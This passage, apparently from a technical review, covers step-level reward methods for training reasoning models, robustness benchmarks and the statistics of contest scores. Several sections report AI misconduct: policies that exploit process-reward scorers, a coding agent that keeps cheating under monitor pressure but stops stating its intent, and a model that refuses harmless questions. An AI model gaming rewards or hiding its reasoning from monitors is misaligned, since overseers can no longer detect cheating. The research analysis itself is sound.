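The gate matters more than the method of combining the scores. It turns a reward that performs very badly into one slightly better than GRPO. The full method beats GRPO by 3.0 points, but it beats the corrected version, which uses no step scores, by only 1.2. About two thirds of the 3.0-point gain comes from one contest set. For the 7-billion-parameter model, the gain over GRPO is 1.6 points.

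VeriGate's step credit is less convincing. For each step, VeriGate adds the step's own score to all later ones, subtracts the group's average sum, and divides by the standard deviation of the group's sums. If every solution in a group had the scores 0.9, 0.9, 0.2 and 0.9, the sums would be 2.9, 2.0, 1.1 and 0.9, and the credits would be about +1.5, +0.3, −0.8 and −1.0. The correct last step would get a larger penalty than the wrong step before it. Longer solutions also have larger sums.

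Agrawal and colleagues prove that the credits do not change if all the sums for a problem shift by the same amount or grow by the same factor, which rules out one way of exploiting the scorer. The proof does not cover a phrase that raises every step's score by 0.1, because that phrase adds 0.4 to the first sum of a four-step solution but only 0.1 to the last.

Exploitation was still less severe than with step scores alone. On a set of hard problems, a policy trained on the product of the step scores averaged 0.51 with the scorer used in training but only 0.03 with an independent scorer. VeriGate's policy averaged 0.20 and 0.14, respectively. Both policies solved fewer than 2% of these problems, so VeriGate's policy scored higher with the independent scorer without being correct more often.

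### Crediting the steps before the first error

Another response is to use the scorer only to locate the first wrong step. In *Save the Good Prefix*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) examined 3,000 wrong solutions from training and found that 88% began with at least one correct step. On average, the correct beginning made up 34% of the steps. They also took AIME 2025 problems that a model had failed to solve in 32 attempts and had it continue from the correct beginnings of its own failed solutions. It then solved 8 of these problems, out of 30 in the contest. The model made 32 new attempts from each beginning, so some of this success may be due to the extra attempts.

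The VPPO method keeps a reward of 1 for correct solutions. In a wrong solution, Qwen's process reward model scores each step, and the first step that scores below 0.8 is treated as the first error. Tokens before that step receive 0.5 and the rest receive 0. VPPO then averages the token rewards within each solution, averages those values across the group, and subtracts the result from the rewards.

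Suppose a group has four right and four wrong solutions, and the rewarded beginning makes up 40% of each wrong one. The average reward is then 0.2 for a wrong solution and 0.6 for the whole group. Right solutions get a credit of +0.4, the correct beginnings of wrong solutions get −0.1, and everything from the first error onwards gets −0.6. The good plan in the counting problem would still get slightly negative credit, but it would be penalised far less than the miscount. If all eight solutions are wrong, the group's average is 0.2, so the correct beginnings get +0.3 and the rest gets −0.2. For an instruction-tuned model, the researchers recommend raising any negative credit on a correct beginning to zero.

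VPPO rewards correct steps regardless of their value, so the restatement in the counting problem gets as much reward as the plan. When the researchers rewarded everything before the first error, the policy learned to split a large step containing a mistake into many small ones, so that more of its text came before the mistake and was rewarded. They reduced this splitting by not rewarding a stretch of text just before the error, equal in length to the question. That length is a rule of thumb, and they call for a more principled solution.

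The next table gives average accuracy on eight sets of mathematics problems, with 16 attempts per problem. The middle column shows results for an older method that mixes the average step score into the reward for the whole solution.

| Model | GRPO | Average step score mixed in | VPPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 33.7% | 31.8% | 35.4% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 36.6% | 35.2% | 38.0% |
| Qwen3-4B, instruction-tuned | 42.9% | 39.8% | 44.8% |

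The same process reward model thus lowered accuracy when its scores entered the reward directly and raised it when they only marked a boundary. The gains over GRPO were 1.4 to 1.9 points, and the scoring added about 10% to the time per update. When Liu and colleagues gave the models 128 attempts at each AIME problem, the share solved at least once was 2.5 to 6.6 points higher with VPPO than with GRPO, which suggests that VPPO preserved some promising approaches that outcome-only training discards.

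Both replies were tested on small models and only on mathematics, where a program can check the final answer. Both still need a reliable outcome check.

### Grading what the model writes

Using step scores as rewards can also influence what a model writes in its reasoning. Researchers and companies read this reasoning to check whether the model is cheating, for instance by special-casing a test instead of solving the task. If training penalizes signs of cheating in the text, the model can avoid the penalty by cheating less or by writing about it less.

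In an experiment at OpenAI, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues penalised a coding agent whenever a monitor found an intention to cheat in its reasoning (*Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, 2025). With strong enough pressure, the agent kept cheating but stopped stating the intention.

A process reward model or judge that supplies rewards also grades the text, even if it checks only for mathematical errors. The policy can raise its score by leaving out a doubtful step or wording it more confidently, much as the policies in Tiwari and colleagues' experiment learned to write in a style that the scorer rated highly.

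Targets computed only from outcomes carry much less of this risk. VinePPO, for example, counts only right answers and does not evaluate the wording. A shortcut therefore has the same value whether or not the text discloses it, provided the results are the same. A learned critic's predictions do depend on the text, but if the critic serves only as a baseline at λ = 1, any bias toward certain wording does not change the average update. That bias can change the update when λ is lower or when the critic's predictions are used as rewards.

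The protection disappears if the outcome check reads the reasoning. A final penalty for admitting to a shortcut would lower the estimated value of every step that led to the admission, and step-level credit would train the policy to leave out the specific sentence that admits it. Outcome-based targets also don't prevent the shortcuts themselves. If special-casing a test passes the check, the steps that lead to it receive high values, and training makes them more likely whether or not the model mentions the shortcut.

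## Tests of robustness in multi-step reasoning

Most of the gains described so far are differences in average accuracy on fixed problem sets such as MATH-500 or AIME. These scores do not show whether a model would still succeed if the numbers changed, the question included an irrelevant sentence or a tool briefly failed. Robustness tests make such changes and compare the results with the score on the original problems. Many of these tests cover large commercial models as well as the open models of about 1 to 70 billion parameters on which researchers have mostly tried step-level targets.

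### New numbers and names

*GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024) turned 100 GSM8K questions into templates by replacing names and numbers with variables. Each template limits the values its variables can take, for instance to those that give a whole-number answer, and a formula gives the correct answer for each version. The researchers generated 50 versions of each question, making 50 test sets of 100 questions, and checked ten versions per template by hand.

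Changing the numbers in the questions lowered accuracy more than changing the names did. For 21 of the 25 models, the score on the original questions was above the middle of the range of scores on the new sets, which suggests that some of the original questions had leaked into the training data.

Scores also varied between sets, by more than 12 points for Gemma 2 9B and about 15 for Phi-3.5-mini. Chance alone could produce spreads this large, although Mirzadeh and colleagues take them as a sign of fragile reasoning. If a model has an 80% chance of solving each question, its score on 100 questions has a standard error of 4 points, and the best and worst of 50 sets will typically be about 18 points apart. The variation does show that the models solved some versions of a question and failed others.

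*Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (Golsefid, 2026) tested four newer or smaller models, including o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, on 4,473 altered versions of the same 100 questions. The alterations covered seven kinds of change at up to five levels of severity. The stronger models coped well with rewording, typing errors and unusual formatting. All four broke down when the prompt contained conflicting instructions, and all did badly on questions with an impossible premise, where they calculated an answer instead of pointing out the problem. Golsefid kept the original numbers, so the study didn't test whether newer models still do worse when the numbers change.

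### Problems that need a different method

A model can solve a problem whose numbers have changed by repeating a memorised method. *MATH-Perturb* (Huang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) tested for this with 279 of the hardest problems in MATH. Twelve doctoral students wrote two variants of each problem. The original method still works on the simple variant, but a small edit makes it fail on the hard one. Both variants have a new answer, so a model can't score by recalling the old one. A second student checked each answer, and the researchers reviewed every problem on which o1-mini disagreed with the students.

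| Model | Original | Simple variant | Hard variant |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 94.3% | 95.0% | 78.5% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 92.5% | 91.0% | 78.1% |
| GPT-4o | 67.0% | 62.0% | 39.4% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct | 58.8% | 51.6% | 27.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 36.6% | 31.5% | 10.0% |

These models date from early 2025 or before, and current ones would probably do much better. The drop on the hard variants could come from memorisation or from the added difficulty. The annotators deliberately made these problems harder, so even a model that had memorised nothing should lose points.

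To separate the causes, Huang and colleagues read solutions to hard variants where the model had solved an easier version. One original problem asks for the probability that three people, chosen at random from ten at a round table, sit in consecutive seats. The answer is 1/12. In the hard variant, the three give presentations in a set order, and the first and third must each sit next to the second, which lowers the probability to 1/36. Claude 3.5 Sonnet sometimes treated this as the original problem and answered 1/12. The researchers attribute 40% of o1-mini's errors and 25% of Claude's to such memorisation. These estimates come from 20 errors, so the true share for o1-mini could be anywhere from about 20% to 60%.

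### Irrelevant material

Mirzadeh and colleagues also added a clause to each question that sounds relevant but isn't. In one question, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, when five of the kiwis are smaller than average. The correct total is 190, but o1-mini subtracted the five small kiwis and got 185. Accuracy fell for every model, by more than 65% for Phi-3-mini. Showing the models eight worked examples of the same question, with different numbers and no extra clause, did not restore accuracy. In Golsefid's later test, Gemini 2.5 Flash handled irrelevant context well, while GPT-4o mini still failed.

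Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *How Is LLM Reasoning Distracted by Irrelevant Context?*, control the amount of distraction exactly. In their benchmark, GSM-DC, a program builds a network of quantities, selects the chain of calculations that leads to the answer and attaches extra quantities that play no part in it. Templates turn the network into a word problem. Because the correct chain is on record, another program can give each solution three scores:

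- step accuracy, which requires every calculation to be right and to use only quantities already worked out,
- path accuracy, which requires the right quantities and no irrelevant ones, whatever the arithmetic,
- answer accuracy.

On problems with five steps, Grok 3 Beta's step accuracy fell from 43% with one distractor (an irrelevant quantity) to 19% with fifteen, and GPT-4.1's fell from 26% to 2%. With 100 problems per condition, both drops are far larger than the sampling error. The paper also reports that Grok's error rate grows as a power of the number of distractors, with an exponent of 0.49 at five steps. This can't describe the step accuracies above, because going from one distractor to fifteen would multiply the initial 57% error rate by 3.8, which would put it above 100%.

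*Lost in the Noise* (Lee, Jo and colleagues, 2026) put distracting text in front of problems from 11 existing datasets, which supply the correct answers. The text was a random document, an unrelated chat or a misleading passage that a language model had written for that question. The researchers filtered out passages that might help answer the question. The table gives accuracy on AIME 2025 and the paper's average over all 11 datasets.

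| Model | AIME, clean | AIME, random document | AIME, misleading passage | All 11, clean | All 11, misleading passage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 87.7 | 81.3 | 83.2 | 77.8 | 48.0 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 93.0 | 86.7 | 90.0 | 72.0 | 50.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 76.0 | 69.8 | 41.4 | 72.4 | 47.6 |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 82.7 | 60.0 | 59.3 | 58.4 | 32.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 41.0 | 31.1 | 26.7 | 32.4 | 6.3 |

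Lee and colleagues report a drop of "up to 80%" in state-of-the-art models. That figure comes from the last row, where an 8-billion-parameter model falls from 32.4 to 6.3. It also reflects their use of a harmonic mean, which one very low score can pull down, and the model scored only 0.8 on one tool-use dataset. With an ordinary average, the model's score would fall from 48.5 to 26.8, or by 45%. Gemini 2.5 Pro lost 38% on the harmonic mean but only 4.5 points on AIME. Its largest losses were on questions about supplied documents, where a model can easily mistake a misleading passage for evidence.

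Zhang, Qiu and colleagues (2026) found in *Seirênes* that misleading hints from a specially trained 4-billion-parameter model cut the accuracy of newer GPT and Gemini models by 4 to 5 points.

### More steps and changing evidence

Longer problems should be harder even for a model whose reasoning is sound, because small error rates compound over more steps. A length test is most informative when accuracy falls faster than compounding predicts. Mirzadeh and colleagues lengthened their questions one clause at a time. In one question, a phone call costs $0.60 a minute for the first ten minutes and $0.50 a minute after that. A longer version adds a third rate after 25 minutes, and the longest also takes 25% off bills above $10. A 60-minute call costs $31 in the first version, $24 in the second and $18 in the third.

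Accuracy fell by more with each added clause, which Mirzadeh and colleagues take as evidence that the models don't reason formally. If every step were equally likely to fail, each added step would lower accuracy by slightly less than the one before. But the clauses weren't equally hard. The discount clause requires a comparison and a percentage, while the original question needs only multiplication and addition.

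*Evaluating Interactive Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Fan, Han et al., 2026) tests models on 474 games in which they have to find a hidden object, such as a number or a graph, by asking questions. A program holds the hidden object, answers the questions and checks the final answer. It creates a new object for each game, so a leaked answer is of little use. Each game has five levels of difficulty, each with more possible objects than the last. From the easiest level to the hardest, Gemini 3.1 Pro's success rate fell from 81% to 68% and GPT-5.4's from 61% to 41%.

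The researchers then altered the games. Telling the same game as a story about patients or vehicles lowered Gemini's success rate by 3 to 7 points, and adding irrelevant text to the rules and replies lowered it by 4. Both models' success rates fell most when the program gave one false reply and corrected it on the next turn, so that the models had to revise a conclusion. Gemini's rate fell from 74% to 58%, and GPT-5.4's fell from 49% to 37%.

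### Unreliable tools

An agent also depends on its tools and on what it reads about them. Zhou, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *AgentRobustBench*, took 199 requests with a known correct tool call from five existing benchmarks and applied 22 kinds of change, most of them modelled on bug reports from real agent software. They sort the changes into four groups:

- noisy text, such as typing errors in the request,
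- extra tools, such as a second tool with the same name and the wrong parameters,
- misleading information about a tool's cost or speed,
- a first call that fails, for instance because the tool times out.

Fixed rules score the calls, without a judge model. The table shows how many points each group of changes cost.

| Model | Clean accuracy | Noisy text | Extra tools | Misleading information | Failed first call |
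|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 60.8% | 1.4 | 19.5 | 44.6 | 23.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 67.3% | 1.9 | 17.1 | 40.9 | 29.3 |
| Qwen3-32B | 75.4% | 2.4 | 10.4 | 36.6 | 37.7 |
| o4-mini | 70.9% | 4.9 | 15.7 | 32.6 | 27.6 |

Each drop has a margin of error of about 7 points, so the drops from noisy text could be zero. The drops in the last two columns are much larger, and bigger models did not reliably avoid them. Models often chose a tool whose name suggested efficiency even when its description listed a higher cost.

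These drops may overstate the models' lack of robustness. The requests with misleading information require the model to weigh cost or speed when choosing between similar tools, which the clean requests don't. One of the five source benchmarks counts towards the clean score but has no items with extra tools or misleading information, so the clean score and the scores for those conditions come from slightly different sets of requests. After a failed first call, a model earns credit only if it then makes the correct call, so a model that reports a refused login to the user gets zero, although that may be the sensible response.

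### What the scores hide

Models with the same average accuracy can differ greatly in how consistently they solve problems. One model with a score of 50% might always solve the same half of the problems, while another might solve every problem half the time. If a problem counted as solved only when a model succeeded four times in a row, the first model would still score 50%, but the second would score about 6%.

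The drop in accuracy from the original problems to the altered ones shows the effect of the change, but its size depends on whether it is measured in percentage points or as a share of the original score. On the hard variants of MATH-Perturb, o1-mini lost 16 points, or 17% of its original score, while Llama 3.1 8B lost 27 points, or 73%. Accuracy can also stay the same when a model solves some problems only in their original form and others only in the altered one. A model that scores 80% on both versions may solve anywhere from 60% to 80% of the problems in both forms.

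Golsefid measures how well models tolerate changes to a problem's text. One measure, the collapse point, is the lowest severity at which a model's accuracy falls below 80% of its own baseline. This makes weak and strong models easier to compare, but it exaggerates small differences between models near the threshold. Another measure, stability, gives more weight to problems whose text has changed more. Since it counts changed characters, a long harmless addition can outweigh a single word that misleads the model.

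A stricter measure counts a problem as solved only if the model answers all its variants correctly. Suppose a model has a 97% chance on each of five variants. If its failures are independent, it gets all five right with probability

0.97⁵ ≈ 0.86

When a test counts a problem as solved only if the model solves every variant of it, the score depends on how failures cluster as well as on accuracy. With five variants per problem, a model with 97% average accuracy scores 97% if it always fails on the same problems, and 85% if it never fails two variants of one problem. Adding variants can also lower the score, so results from tests with different numbers of variants aren't comparable.

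All these measures can miss faulty reasoning behind a correct answer. In GSM-DC, answer accuracy stayed relatively high while step accuracy fell. Yang and colleagues attribute this to the strict answer format the models had learned from examples. But the benchmark's arithmetic keeps only remainders after division by 5, so a random guess among the five possible answers is right a fifth of the time. Checking the steps catches such lucky answers, but it requires a recorded solution, and a checker may reject a valid solution that differs from the recorded one.

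Scores may also reflect failures that have little to do with reasoning. Gemini 3.1 Pro broke the required format in 316 of Fan and colleagues' games. If that count covers all 2,370 games in the undisturbed test, format errors caused about half of the model's failures.

### Getting it right every time

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) applies the all-variants measure to 18 recent commercial models. The test has 544 questions that people find easy, grouped into 136 families of one original and three close variants. Each model answered every question six times. The researchers used these answers to estimate each model's chance of giving 16 correct answers in a row, four to each question in a family.

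The five best models scored 96% to 98% on a single try but averaged only 86% on this stricter measure. The best, GPT-6.2 Astra, fell from 97.8% to 92.4%. Claude Opus 5.5 fell from 91.2% to 63.0%, partly because it refused some harmless questions, which lowered its score by 4.4 points.

If all 16 attempts were independent, a model with 97% accuracy would succeed on only 61% of families. The leading models did better because their failures tended to repeat on the same question. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 97.8% on one attempt and 97.5% when all four attempts had to be correct, so it got nearly every question either always right or always wrong. Its failures on different variants were much closer to independent. Full independence would predict success on 90.4% of families (97.5% to the fourth power), and the measured rate was 92.4%. Testing variants therefore found more of this model's failures than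 repeating the same question would have.

The result is stronger evidence about reliability in general than about long reasoning. More than half of the questions include an image, and mistakes in reading images caused 73% of the wrong answers. On mathematical and rule-following tasks, GPT-6.2 Astra reached 98.3% even on the strict measure. Gemini 4 Carbon's score on those tasks rose from 55.1% at low reasoning effort to 97.5% at high effort, while its score on visual tasks rose only from 66.8% to 69.9%.

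### Faults in the tests

If test problems leak into the training data, a model can recall answers instead of working them out. MATH-Perturb reports a clear case of memorised training problems. MetaMath-13B solved 32% of the original problems from the MATH training set, but 7% of simple variants of those problems and 5% of the original problems from the test set. Changing the numbers in a problem can expose recalled answers but not a memorised method. Kelly and colleagues keep 432 of their 544 questions private, which protects the test from leaks for longer.

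A variant may also be harder by accident, even if originals and variants are about equally difficult on average, as Kelly and colleagues found. In one family, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant, giving 78 wrong answers in 108 attempts. The other three questions together produced 11 wrong answers. Reviewers had judged the logic and answer of the harder variant to be sound.

Faulty questions and answers are common even when experts write them. Kelly and colleagues began with 315 families and dropped 64 because fewer than three of four people could solve the original. An audit then removed 115 of the remaining 251 for ambiguous wording, wrong answers, unfair variants or grading problems. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) reports that 16 of 99 closely reviewed physics questions from *Humanity's Last Exam*, a widely used set of expert questions, had reference answers that were wrong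 or physically impossible. Such faults lower scores more under strict scoring. If 2% of the reference answers are wrong and the errors are spread at random, a perfect model would score 98% on single questions but 92% on families of four.

On easy tests, the best models score almost the same, so further improvement barely shows. Researchers avoid this by selecting questions that current models fail. Humanity's First Exam includes only questions that at least one model in a small panel failed, and Fan and colleagues discarded games that their panel won more than 90% of the time. This selection keeps a test useful, but the test's failure rate no longer represents ordinary use. It can also put the panel models at a disadvantage, since some questions are kept because those models failed them by bad luck. Kelly and colleagues largely avoid this second problem, because 16 of the 18 models they ranked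 came out after they had written the questions.

### The error on a 30-problem contest

Much of the work on step-level targets relies on AIME, an American mathematics contest with 30 problems a year. If a model attempts each problem once and its true accuracy is p, the standard error of its score is √(p(1 − p)/30). That is 9.1 points at 50% accuracy and 7.3 at 80%. The usual 95% margin is about twice as large, so a score of 50% is compatible with a true accuracy from about 32% to 68%.

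Researchers often average over many attempts per problem, which removes only part of this error. Let pᵢ be the model's chance of solving problem i. With k attempts at each of n problems, the standard error is

√( (V + W/k) / n )

where V is the variance of pᵢ between problems and W is the average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ). W measures luck within a problem, and more attempts shrink it. V reflects which problems happened to be in the contest, and more attempts leave it unchanged.

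Suppose a model always solves 10 of the 30 problems, never solves another 10 and solves the rest half the time. Then V is 1/6 and W is 1/12.

| Attempts per problem | Error for these 30 problems | Error for problems of this kind |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.3 points | 9.1 points |
| 8 | 1.9 points | 7.7 points |
| 32 | 0.9 points | 7.5 points |
| Unlimited | 0 | 7.5 points |

Averaging over 32 attempts makes the score precise for this contest but leaves it nearly as uncertain for similar problems. Averaging also doesn't correct for leaked problems or for luck in training, where a second run of the same method might produce a better or worse model.

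Comparing two models on the same problems helps because differences in difficulty partly cancel. The error then depends on how much the gap between the models varies from problem to problem. If a distracting passage makes a model fail two problems that it used to solve every time and leaves the other 28 unaffected, its score drops by 6.7 points with a standard error of 4.6. Gemini 2.5 Pro lost 4.5 points to misleading passages on AIME, which is less than one and a half problems. Some of the gains from step-level training, including those of PURE and GenAC, came mostly from small contest sets like this one. Only using more problems reduces this part of the error, and cutting it from 7.5 points to 2 would take about 420 problems in total.

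## Whether the gains transfer beyond the training data

Training on competition mathematics usually makes a model better at competition mathematics, with or without step-level value targets. To learn whether the targets also improve reasoning on unfamiliar problems, researchers have to separate the effect of the targets from the effect of the training as a whole. In a fair test, they train two copies of one model on the same problems with the same amount of computation, using step values for one copy and only final answers for the other. They then test both copies on problems that differ from the training set in a stated respect, such as subject, length or the presence of distracting material.

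The outcome-only copy is essential because ordinary reinforcement learning can also improve results on unfamiliar problems. Suppose a model scores 20% on science questions before training, 55% after outcome-only training on mathematics, and 58% after training with step values. The total gain with step values is 38 points, but the step values account for only 3 of them. None of the studies below meets every condition, and the one with the most striking result has no outcome-only copy.

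### From competition mathematics to other subjects

Li and colleagues' evaluation of SP3O comes closest to a fair test of transfer. They trained two Qwen3 base models on the same competition problems using ordinary PPO, GRPO and SP3O, which trains PPO's critic at only a few points in each solution. They then tested the models on six other sets: school-level (ARC-C) and graduate-level (GPQA) science questions, exam questions in many subjects (MMLU-Pro and AGIEval), difficult language and logic tasks (BBH), and logic-grid puzzles (ZebraLogic). The table gives average accuracy over four attempts per question.

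| Model | Before training | PPO | GRPO | SP3O |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 19.26% | 51.95% | 56.44% | 59.28% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 38.21% | 64.38% | 64.91% | 66.37% |

SP3O improved the smaller model by 40.0 points and the larger one by 28.2. GRPO, which has no critic, improved them by 37.2 and 26.7 points. Better step values therefore account for about 7% of SP3O's improvement on the smaller model and 5% on the larger one. If the comparison is with ordinary PPO instead, the shares are 18% and 7%.

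Even the large part of the gain that every method shares is only partly due to better reasoning. Before training, the smaller model scored 14% on GPQA, below the 25% expected from guessing among four options, so it must often have failed to give a usable answer. Reinforcement learning teaches a base model to finish its solutions and state an answer in the expected form, which helps in any subject.

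PPO is a better baseline than GRPO for judging the step values, because SP3O differs from PPO only in where the critic's loss applies. SP3O kept almost all of its gain over PPO outside mathematics. With the smaller model, it led PPO by 8.0 points on mathematics and 7.3 on the other sets, and with the larger model it led by 2.0 points on both. Its lead over GRPO shrank by about half outside mathematics, from 6.3 to 2.8 points with the smaller model and from 2.6 to 1.5 with the larger one.

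The lead over GRPO is also very uneven.

| Test set | SP3O minus GRPO, 4B | SP3O minus GRPO, 8B |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-C | +0.06 | +0.09 |
| GPQA | 0.00 | +0.45 |
| MMLU-Pro | +4.88 | −0.44 |
| AGIEval | +3.26 | +1.80 |
| BBH | +2.18 | +2.79 |
| ZebraLogic | +6.62 | +4.05 |

For both the smaller and the larger model, the two methods differ most on logic-grid puzzles. These puzzles need a long chain of deductions in which one wrong elimination can invalidate all the later ones, so accurate credit for steps should help most there. The two methods perform almost equally on science questions, which depend more on knowledge.

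This explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is limited. Li and colleagues report no error ranges and do not state how long they trained with each method. Nearly all of the larger model's lead comes from the last three sets in the table, which a language model graded. The smaller SP3O model also writes longer solutions, which may help with puzzles regardless of what the critic has learned. MMLU-Pro and AGIEval include some mathematics, so they only partly test transfer to other subjects.

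### A second mathematics test

DVO, which trains the policy to match stored step values, has a weaker test of transfer. Zhang and colleagues trained models on mathematics problems and used AGIEval-Math as an out-of-domain test. DVO raised Llama 3 8B's score on it from 23.5% to 27.9%, while the best alternative, KTO, reached 24.3%. This gain may not count as transfer, because the scores suggest that AGIEval-Math differs very little from MATH, one of the two in-domain test sets.

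| Model | MATH, before | AGIEval-Math, before | DVO's gain, MATH | DVO's gain, AGIEval-Math |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeekMath 7B | 44.4% | 43.4% | +3.2 | +2.9 |
| Llama 3 8B | 22.5% | 23.5% | +4.0 | +4.4 |
| Llama 3 70B | 34.9% | 33.8% | +5.4 | +5.1 |

Before training, each model's scores on MATH and AGIEval-Math were about one point apart, even though scores ranged from 22% to 44% across models. The gains on the two sets also differ by at most half a point. AGIEval consists of questions from human exams and contests, and MATH of contest problems, so the two sets probably share a source and may share problems. The AGIEval-Math result is best treated as a second measurement of the gain on MATH.

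The study compared DVO with KTO, RFT and DPO on whole solutions, all of which used only final answers. DVO beat the best of them by 1.5 to 3.6 points on AGIEval-Math. But these are all offline methods, and the study did not run the benchmark on any model trained with online reinforcement learning.

Zhang and colleagues also trained Llama 3 8B on three sets of commonsense and science questions and tested it on a fourth, SciQ. DVO raised accuracy from 90.7% to 92.4%, compared with 91.6% for Step-DPO and 91.5% for KTO. Imitating correct solutions (RFT) lowered accuracy to 87.0%. All four sets are multiple-choice, and a model that already scores 91% has little room to improve, so DVO's 0.8-point lead over Step-DPO is weak evidence either way.

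### From question answering to mathematics and back

Goldie, Mirhoseini and colleagues (2025) tested a much larger change of task in *Synthetic Data Generation & Multi-Step RL for Reasoning & Tool Use*. Their method, SWiRL (step-wise reinforcement learning), trains a model to solve problems in several steps with a tool. They trained one model to answer questions with a search engine and another to solve word problems with a calculator, then tested each on the other's task.

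1. Gemma 2 27B, an open model from Google, receives a problem and a tool. At each step it reasons, then either calls the tool or gives a final answer. A program returns the tool's result before the next step.
2. The model makes five runs on each of 10,000 HotPotQA questions, which require facts from several Wikipedia paragraphs, or on each of 7,500 GSM8K problems. A run has at most five steps on HotPotQA and ten on GSM8K.
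3. A judge, Gemini 1.5 Pro Thinking, decides whether each action is reasonable given everything before it. The researchers keep a run only if every action passes, even if the final answer is wrong.
4. A program splits each run with k actions into k training examples. Each example contains everything up to one action.
5. During training, the model writes a new action for each stored context, Gemini 1.5 Pro scores it, and a policy-gradient update makes high-scoring actions more likely.

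The training objective is

J = E[R(a | s)]

where s is a stored context, a is the action that the current model writes there and R is the judge's score. The next context always comes from the stored run, so a new action never affects what follows. This saves time because no tool has to run during training. But the score reflects only how sensible an action looks when the model takes it, so a reasonable search that leads nowhere can still earn full reward. SWiRL's target is therefore closer to step correctness than to value.

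The table shows accuracy on GSM8K and on four sets of questions that require several searches. One of these sets, CofCA, draws its questions from an altered version of Wikipedia, so a model cannot answer them from memory.

| Training | GSM8K | HotPotQA | CofCA | BeerQA | MuSiQue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65% | 65% | 54% | 59% | 45% |
| SWiRL on GSM8K | 79% | 71% | 56% | 68% | 49% |
| SWiRL on HotPotQA | 76% | 73% | 62% | 68% | 50% |

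The headline figures for transfer, 16.9% and 9.2%, are relative gains. Training on HotPotQA raised accuracy on GSM8K by 11 points, which is 16.9% of the original 65%. Training on GSM8K raised accuracy on HotPotQA by 6 points, or 9.2%. The introduction also lists a 21.5% gain on GSM8K as a result of training on HotPotQA, but in the results section that gain comes from training on GSM8K itself.

Each score comes from 300 problems. If the samples were independent, the difference between two scores would have a standard error of almost 4 points. The gain from transfer to mathematics would then be about three standard errors from zero, and the gain from transfer to HotPotQA only about one and a half. In a check with 1,500 problems, accuracy on GSM8K rose from 68.5% to 76.5%. This 8-point gain is smaller than the original but well outside the margins of error, which are just over 2 points for each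 score. The evidence for transfer from mathematics to HotPotQA still comes from only 300 problems.

Selecting runs by their steps worked better than selecting them by their final answers. On every question set except MuSiQue, keeping only runs with correct answers gave worse results than not filtering. Goldie and colleagues suggest that SWiRL benefits from training on both successful and failed runs. Training the model simply to imitate the runs made it worse, even when Gemini 1.5 Pro had written them.

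Some of the transfer may come from learning a general routine for using tools. On BeerQA, a model trained on arithmetic did exactly as well as one trained on HotPotQA, even though BeerQA extends HotPotQA. Both training tasks teach the model to break a problem into parts, query a tool and stop when it has enough information. But SWiRL also improved results without a tool, so the model learned more than how to make tool calls.

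Goldie and colleagues attribute the transfer to better steps. After the model was trained on HotPotQA, its average share of sound steps on GSM8K rose from 87.5% to 91.6%. But the judge that assessed these steps had also filtered the training data, and a closely related model had supplied the rewards. The trained model may have learned to produce steps that such judges accept, as policies in other experiments learned to exploit their scorers.

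SWiRL also lacks a comparison model trained with rewards only for final answers. The outcome filter is no substitute, because it changes only which contexts enter the training data, and the judge still rewards every step. The experiment is good evidence that this training transfers between tasks, but rewarding only final answers might have transferred just as well. The scores may also have transferred some of Gemini 1.5 Pro's knowledge, although the trained model beat Gemini on CofCA and BeerQA and so did more than imitate it.

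These results come from one 27-billion-parameter model. Gemma models with 2 and 9 billion parameters improved on HotPotQA after training on it, but their results on the other question sets were mixed. Most work on step-level targets uses models closer to these smaller sizes.

### Training against distraction

Researchers can also train a model directly on the kind of difficulty it will face. Yang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.2 1B on 30,000 worked solutions from GSM-DC, the benchmark that adds irrelevant quantities to word problems. The training problems needed up to 15 steps, and the hardest test problems needed 22. The next table shows step accuracy on test problems with irrelevant quantities. A solution counts as correct on this measure only if every calculation in it is right.

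| Distractors in training | Up to 15 steps | More than 15 steps | More than 15 steps, with guided search |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.9% | 13.2% | 15.8% |
| Few | 64.8% | 6.9% | 9.6% |
| Medium | 65.8% | 7.2% | 13.5% |
| Many | 78.0% | 18.6% | 24.2% |
| Mixed | 73.2% | 15.3% | 19.1% |

Every form of distraction training helped on problems of familiar length. On longer problems, training with few or medium distractors did worse than training with none. The results support Yang and colleagues' conclusion that difficult distractors are the most useful, but the researchers don't explain why easier ones would do harm.

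The benefit of mixed distractors also shrank quickly as the number of steps grew. Up to 15 steps, the model trained with them was 37 points more accurate than the one trained without. At 16 steps the gap was 11 points, and at 22 steps it was 0.3 points, with both models near 6%. So learning to ignore irrelevant quantities did not teach this small model to reason through longer chains.

The last column shows results with step scores used at test time. Yang and colleagues trained a process reward model on solutions with planted distractors and arithmetic errors, then used it to choose among candidate next steps. This raised accuracy on the longer problems by 2.6 to 6.3 points. However, the search involves generating more text for each problem, and the plain model didn't get the same extra computation. The scores weren't used to train the policy, so the result concerns search rather than step-level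 training targets.

In *Lost in the Noise*, Lee and colleagues added an intermediate reward to training. They used GRPO to train three models on questions that came with distracting text and sometimes a useful hint. One version of each model received a reward only for the final answer. The other also received a reward for copying or paraphrasing the helpful material into a marked part of its reasoning, if a judge model found that this part matched a reference. The table shows the harmonic mean of the scores on 11 test datasets, with three kinds of distraction.

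| Model | Distraction | No training | Outcome reward | Outcome and source rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | random document | 35.7 | 38.1 | 44.6 |
| Qwen3-4B | unrelated chat | 34.8 | 39.2 | 40.8 |
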